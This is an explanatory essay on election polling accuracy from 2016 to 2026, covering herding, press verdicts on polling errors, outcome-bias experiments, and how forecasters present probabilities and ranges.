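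When many pollsters copy other polls, the polling average becomes less accurate. If ten independent polls each have a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If nine of the pollsters copy the first, the average is no better than a single poll, although ten matching results look reassuring.

The 2024 polls were suspiciously close together. In presidential swing states, the standard deviation of the polls' margins within a state was 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. For simple random samples in a close race, it should be about 100/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of people interviewed in each poll. Samples of about 900 people would give a standard deviation of 3.3 points, but it would take samples of about 1,900 to bring it down to 2.3.

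Silver Bulletin attributed part of that year's small average error to herding. AAPOR disagreed after testing for it. Its task force compared each poll's distance from the average of other polls in the seven days before its release with its distance from the average in the seven days after. A pollster who copies others should be closer to the earlier polls. Across all the firms, the two distances did not differ significantly, and only one firm was significantly closer to the earlier polls.

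AAPOR says the pollsters' published figures varied little because pollsters had adopted similar methods, especially weighting by party or past vote. To check this, its task force took raw data from several pollsters and weighted it all the same way, by demographics and 2020 vote. The results varied much less than the raw data, and about as little as the published figures.

That is good evidence that the polls could have been this similar without herding, but the test could have missed some herding. When a race barely moves, the averages before and after a poll are almost the same, so a result copied from the earlier average will be about as close to the later one. The test also can't detect unpublished polls.

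Similar methods can have some of the same drawbacks as herding. If most pollsters weight their samples to match the last electorate and the next electorate is different, they will all miss in the same direction. Rothschild raises this as a possible cause of the 2026 error, since pollsters had adopted this weighting to stop underestimating Trump.

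## How the press and the public judge forecasters

The 2016 and 2020 polls both got bad press, and verdicts on the 2026 polls were mixed. If people judged polls only by whether they picked the winner, the press should have been bad for the 2016 polls but good for those of 2020 and 2026.

### Four elections and their verdicts

The table gives average signed errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The figures for 2016 to 2024 come from AAPOR's full review, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues. They rebuilt the data for earlier years, so their 2020 figures are a few tenths of a point lower than those AAPOR first published. The 2026 figures are from Morris and cover the national House vote and the Senate races.

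| Election | Did the polls name the winner? | National error | State error | Verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No. Clinton led, and won the popular vote but not the presidency | 1.0 towards Democrats | 3.3 towards Democrats | Harsh |
| 2020 | Yes | 3.7 towards Democrats | 4.0 towards Democrats | Harsh |
| 2024 | Not clearly. The best-known models were at or near 50–50 | 2.5 towards Democrats | 2.6 towards Democrats | Good from AAPOR, worse from critics and many voters |
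| 2026 | Yes, for the House | About 5 towards Republicans | 3.3 towards Republicans | Mixed |

Gelman (2021) wrote in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* that polling "got a black eye" after 2016. Yet that year's national polls missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points, ignoring direction, the smallest error in any presidential election from 2000 to 2024. The 2012 national polls missed by more, 3.1 points on average, but they understated support for Barack Obama, who won as forecasters expected.

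The bad reputation of the 2016 polls has some basis, though. The state polls missed by 5.7 points on average, the largest error in the same seven elections, and state results decide who becomes president.

The profession and the public seem to remember 2024 differently. Pasek and colleagues call it "a good year for public polling". More than half of the late presidential polls came within 3 points of the result, and the average miss in the states fell to 3.0 points. But in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (2026), the British commentator Peter Kellner lists both 2016 and 2024 as years when pollsters predicted Trump's defeat. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff, who writes that Democratic voters remembered 2016 and 2024 as misses of about three points each.

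Novicoff's numbers are about right for the signed error, which was 3.1 points in 2016 and 2.7 in 2024 across all offices. The average absolute error fell much more, from 5.2 points to 3.3. Individual polls were much more accurate in 2024, but they still overstated the Democrats by nearly as much as in 2016, and the Democratic presidential candidate lost in both years.

For 2026, the size of the failure depends on what one counts:

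- Rothschild used the national House vote and found a miss of roughly 4 points, larger than the average partisan errors of 2016 and 2024 and similar to that of 2020.
- Kellner used the same vote a week later, when the Democrats' lead had grown to about 14 points. That made the miss about 5 points, which he called the largest in any presidential or midterm election this century.
- Morris averaged the House vote with individual races for senator, representative and governor. Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. On this measure 2026 ranks fourth, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016.

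The Axios headline that polls missed by more than in 2016 is true of the national vote but not of Morris's average. Morris called 2020 "a bad year for the polls, but not a historic one."

### Was the winner all that mattered?

The 2016 and 2020 elections come close to a natural experiment, because the polls' errors in the battleground states were similar in size but the polls named the winner only in 2020. Lambert found that FiveThirtyEight's average miss in those states grew slightly while its wrong calls fell from five to two. The three largest misses in both years were in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin. In Wisconsin, the miss grew from 6.0 points to 7.7, even though FiveThirtyEight called the state correctly only in 2020.

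Other measures give mixed results on whether the polls got worse. RealClearPolitics' averages missed by 3.0 points in 2016 and 2.9 in 2020. In AAPOR's newer data, the average miss nearly doubled in the national polls, from 2.1 points to 4.1, but fell from 5.7 to 4.8 in the state polls, many of which came from states that were never close. No measure shows enough improvement to justify calling the polls a disaster in 2016 and a success in 2020.

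*The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* describes the commentary on the 2020 polls as "just as harsh" as in 2016. Its examples include a Yahoo! Finance writer who saw an "absolutely massive failure of polling" and a New York Times headline about whether 2020 had killed polling. Lambert had expected a milder backlash, since commentators should have been much kinder in 2020 if only the winner mattered.

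These examples refute the claim that naming the winner always protects pollsters from criticism. They can't show that the backlash was equally strong, because Barnett and his co-author quote only five pieces and nobody counted the coverage in either year. Columnists may also judge polls differently from the public. News organizations did not declare Biden the winner until 7 November, four days after the vote, so the earliest critics were writing before they knew whether the polls had named the right winner.

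In 2026 the people who judged polls by the winner were often pollsters. AllSides' *What the Polls Missed about the Midterms* (2026) quotes Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, as saying the polls were "directionally correct" because they had pointed to a wave, though probably not a tsunami. Daron Shaw, a Republican pollster, and David Paleologos, who runs Suffolk University's polls, agreed about the direction. Silver had defended the 2020 polls in much the same way. Pollsters have an obvious interest in this standard when their margins are off, but Keeter, who works for Pew, gave equal weight to both findings, that the polls had the direction right and that they generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

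Journalists paid more attention to margins in 2026, but they still cared about winners. Stevenson wrote that the polling story of the year could not come down to whether the winner had been narrowly ahead. Stevenson's article still opens with the two races in which the polling average had the wrong candidate ahead, the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race. It lists South Carolina's 7.0-point miss third, above three larger misses in races that the averages called correctly. One of those three was the Georgia governor's race, where the average had the Democrat ahead by 0.3 points and she won by 8.6.

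### Near misses, disappointment and surprise

People probably judged the 2020 polls harshly partly because the polls had led them to expect a comfortable Biden victory and came close to having the wrong winner. If Biden's margin had been 0.7 points lower in every state, the electoral college would have tied. In 2026 the Democrats won the House vote by about 14 points, so a slightly different count would not have made the polls wrong about the winner.

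Polls can put the wrong candidate ahead only when they underestimate the winner, as they did in 2026. Yet the press and the public seem to have judged this more dangerous kind of error less harshly, probably because a winner who does better than expected disappoints only the other side.

Kellner writes openly as a progressive, and says that pollsters had a habit of letting his side down. In 2026 they were "even more inaccurate, but helpfully so". He adds that he would have enjoyed Trump's humiliation less if they had foreseen the landslide. In 2020, by contrast, both sides had something to complain about. Biden's supporters had expected a bigger win, and Trump had called unfavourable polls "fake news" throughout.

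Surprise alone doesn't explain the verdicts well. Many people were more surprised by the 2026 results than the polling error would suggest, because they had not believed the polls. Novicoff writes that Democrats saw a nine-point lead and "braced for disappointment". Isaac Saul, who edits the newsletter Tangle, said that the polling average had been hard to accept. According to *The tortured pollsters department* (2026), the journalist Eric Garcia dismissed an AtlasIntel poll showing Roy Cooper 15 points ahead in North Carolina's Senate race, citing what he called the firm's uneven record. Cooper won by about 19.5 points.

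A reader who expected the Democrats to win by 5 points and saw them win by 14 would have been off by 9 points, although the polls were off by only 5. The other 4 points came from the reader's own adjustment to the polls, but it is easy to blame the polls for the whole surprise.

Even people who are pleased by a polling error sometimes criticize pollsters for it. Garcia said before the election that polls were probably underestimating Democrats, and still complained afterwards that they had done so "terribly".

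Comparing four elections can't separate these explanations, because the elections differed in several ways at once. In 2016 the polls named the wrong winner, and the result shocked and disappointed many of the people who wrote about it. The 2020 result was a near miss, with a smaller victory than expected, and the polls erred in the same direction as in 2016. To isolate the outcome's effect on how people judge forecasters, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

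### Experiments on outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known when making it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 University of Pennsylvania students 15 short cases about medical decisions. The students rated each decision from 3 (so clearly correct that the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (inexcusable).

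In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have bypass surgery. The surgery would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

On these figures, the operation was a good bet. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, a patient can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. The 92% chance of surviving is close to the 89% chance of winning that FiveThirtyEight gave Biden.

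The students gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%.

The experiment was small. It probably understated the effect, because each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Someone judging an election forecast sees only one outcome, so they have no earlier rating to repeat.

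Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) fixed both problems in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They recruited 707 people online and kept 692 after exclusions. Each person read only one version of the heart case. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the 8% risk. In half of the versions, the patient made the decision instead of the physician.

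| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Dividing each difference by the typical spread of the ratings gives an effect size, *d*, of 1.1 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. If the ratings followed bell curves, there would be about a 78% chance that a random person who read that the physician's operation had succeeded would give a higher rating than one who read that it had failed. Without outcome bias, that chance would be 50%.

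Participants rated the decision much lower when the patient died, but the average rating was still above zero, which means they leaned, on average, towards calling the decision correct. So the bias doesn't make people condemn every decision that turns out badly.

*Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* extends the result beyond medicine. Its 46 participants rated decisions in four dilemmas, and the outcome affected their ratings in all four. The overall effect size was 1.69. This can't be compared directly with the 1.1 in the larger study, because each person rated both outcomes and the effect size for that design is calculated with a different measure of spread.

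Rating a forecaster differs somewhat from rating a physician, because a forecaster doesn't choose an action and a forecast of 89% already implies that the other result should occur 11% of the time. *Good probabilistic forecasters* (1996) is closer to the case of elections because it examines how people who use probability forecasts judge those who make them. It found reliable and important differences between users' criteria and the formal ones, so a forecaster with an excellent Brier score may not have an excellent reputation.

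### When judging by results is sensible

Most people can't see how a pollster works, so those who judge pollsters by results may do so because they have little other information.

Baron and Hershey accept that when people judging a decision can't see what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision was bad. Their example is a space-shuttle accident, after which it is reasonable to suspect that someone made a mistake. Outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. The argument applies well to pollsters who keep their methods secret, as Trafalgar did.

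Suppose that half of all forecasters are good, with favourites that win 80% of the time, and half are poor, with favourites that win 60% of the time. A reader knows nothing about a forecaster except that the latest favourite lost. The chance that the forecaster is one of the good ones is now

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 33%

Lowering one's trust from 50% to 33% after this failure is correct, not biased. A success would have raised it to 57%.

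A reader who has seen more of a forecaster's record should react less to one wrong call. If the same forecaster had already been right in 16 of 20 independent races, the chance that they were good would be 86%, and another wrong call would lower it only to 76%. This assumes that all the races were equally hard to call.

The participants in the outcome-bias experiments had less of an excuse for judging a decision by its outcome, because they knew the risk. They might still have suspected that a physician knew something about the patient that wasn't reflected in the 8% figure. That could explain why the effect was larger when a physician made the decision than when the patient did. But the effect was still large when the patient decided, so this suspicion is unlikely to explain all of it.

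Most participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 in every version. The bias also appeared among the minority who said that outcomes should not count, with an effect size of 0.64 and a wide range of uncertainty (0.21 to 1.08). Both findings fit Baron and Hershey's main explanation, which is that judging by results is a useful rule that people keep using even when they already have better information.

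A related error is *hindsight bias*, in which people who know what happened think it was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey describe experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew the outcome overestimated how likely others would have thought it beforehand.

Kellner's account of 2026 may show both errors. Some weeks before the vote, two Democratic insiders, one of them the pollster Stan Greenberg, assured him that their party would win big. He feared partisan passion was biasing their judgement. After the landslide, he wished he had trusted them. But insiders often expect their own party to win, so discounting such predictions is a sound habit, and one success isn't much reason to give it up.

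Judging forecasters by results doesn't have to mean judging them only by whether they picked the winner, since the margin is as easy to look up. Readers don't need to know a pollster's methods to see that a 17-point lead in Wisconsin was a poor estimate of a 0.6-point win.

### The wrong side of maybe

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, calls one common mistake the "wrong side of maybe". If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it stays dry, people say the forecast was wrong because 70% is on the wrong side of 50%, as if the forecaster had promised rain. But when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, it stays dry three times in ten.

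People may remember 2024 as a year when forecasters predicted Trump's defeat partly because they read Harris's slight advantage as a prediction that she would win. The Economist gave her a 56% chance and Trump 44%, so his victory is little reason to think the forecast was wrong.

A forecaster who knows that readers think this way has a reason to misstate the probability. Gelman writes from experience that a public forecast of a one-time event shouldn't be needlessly vague, but that a precise forecast in the wrong direction is embarrassing.

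A simple model shows how the same readers can push forecasters both towards exaggeration and towards vagueness. Suppose that readers praise a forecaster when the favourite wins and blame the forecaster when the favourite loses, in both cases in proportion to how far the stated probability *q* was above 50%. Blame counts *k* times as much as praise. If the forecaster believes that the favourite's chance is *p*, the expected effect on reputation is

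*p*(*q* − ½) − *k*(1 − *p*)(*q* − ½) = (*q* − ½) × [*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)]

The term in square brackets doesn't depend on *q*, so the forecaster does best by setting *q* to 100% if the term is positive and to 50% if it is negative. The term changes sign at *p* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Forecaster's honest belief | Blame equals praise | Blame counts three times as much | Blame counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
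| 60% | Say 100% | Say 50% | Say 50% |
| 80% | Say 100% | Say 100% | Say 50% |
| 95% | Say 100% | Say 100% | Say 100% |

In this model, forecasters never do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Real readers are less mechanical than the model assumes, and a forecaster with a long career also has to think about calibration. But the model explains why a forecaster might exaggerate their confidence about a safe race and hedge about a close one.

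A forecaster can also hedge by giving a range. On 30 October 2026, the Cook Political Report expected Democrats to gain between two and six Senate seats, according to AllSides. They needed four for a majority, so the range allowed for either party to control the Senate. Cook could therefore be wrong about the size of the gain but not about which party won control. Democrats gained at least seven seats, and AllSides concluded that Cook had "lowballed" them.

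Pollsters, too, may adjust their numbers to avoid blame. Lakshya Jain, who built a forecast model for the magazine The Argument, thought pollsters in 2026 were willing to underestimate Democrats because the industry's reputation could not survive underestimating Trump's voters again. Novicoff likewise wrote that pollsters' adjustments served two purposes, accuracy and "not getting burned again".

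Such lopsided blame can have a large effect. Suppose that blame grows in proportion to the miss, and that a pollster expects three times as much blame per point for understating Republicans as for understating Democrats. The pollster minimizes the expected blame by publishing a margin that has a 75% chance of being too favourable to Republicans. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the pollster would shift the honest estimate 2.7 points toward Republicans. The average error in 2026 was 3.5 points in the same direction.

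That resemblance doesn't prove that pollsters shaded their numbers. Morris thinks most of the miss came from likely-voter models, which pollsters use to predict which respondents will vote. In his own poll, people who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, close to the margin of about 5 among people who turned out in 2026. The poll had therefore reached the right mix of past voters, and its definite voters favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. The models that relied most on past turnout seem to have done worst.

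Pollsters use judgement to choose a likely-voter model, so fear of blame could influence their choice without anyone cheating. Silver suspected that Marist College had acted more deliberately in Maine. He argued before the election that it had made an implausibly large adjustment against the Democrats there to bring its poll closer to the consensus. Both Democrats then did better than Marist's poll had shown. This fits Silver's theory, but Marist could also have made an honest mistake in its model, as many pollsters did that year.

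### What presentation can change

How forecasters present a probability may affect how people judge it and what they do with it. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes concluded in 2020 that coverage built around win probabilities "confuses and demobilizes" the public, according to *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024*. They found that Clinton supporters who were confident of her victory in 2016 were less likely to vote. This association doesn't establish that the forecasts kept anyone at home, because confident supporters may have differed from worried ones in other ways.

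Other research that Barnett and his co-author summarize suggests that polls can influence voters in more than one direction. In an experiment by Mike Farjam, options that were already ahead gained an average of 7% more of the votes after participants saw polls. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that turnout rises when polls show a close race. Polls showing a large lead might therefore attract some voters to the leader while persuading others that they don't need to vote.

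A range can make the chance of an upset more visible than a single probability does. The Economist's final 2020 forecast gave Biden a 97% chance of winning, but Gelman also reports that the same model predicted a range of 259 to 415 electoral votes. Biden needed 270, so the bottom of the range was a defeat. A reader who saw only the 97% might have taken victory for granted. The range is also more useful than the winner for checking the forecast afterwards. Biden's 306 electoral votes were inside it, but well below the middle.

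Stating the probability as a frequency also helps because it puts the less likely result into words. "Trump wins in about one of nine elections like this" means the same as an 89% chance for Biden, but it is harder to read as a promise that Biden will win, and it can't be mistaken for a vote share. It still doesn't give the expected margin, so it doesn't prepare readers for a narrow win.

The most informative format gives the probability, the expected margin and a range together. Using the earlier bell curve for the deciding state, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a forecaster who gives Biden an 89% chance could add, "Biden is ahead by 5 points. Four times out of five, we expect a result between a tie and Biden +10." If Biden then wins by 0.6 points, readers can see that the forecast was more than 4 points too high and that an error of this size was within the stated range. If he loses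 by 0.6 instead, the result falls just outside the range, and the error is only 1.2 points larger. Readers who had seen only the 89% would call the forecast right in the first case and wrong in the second.

Readers would still need to check how wide the range is, because a forecaster who always predicted a result between Trump +30 and Biden +30 would almost never be wrong in a swing state but would tell them nothing useful.
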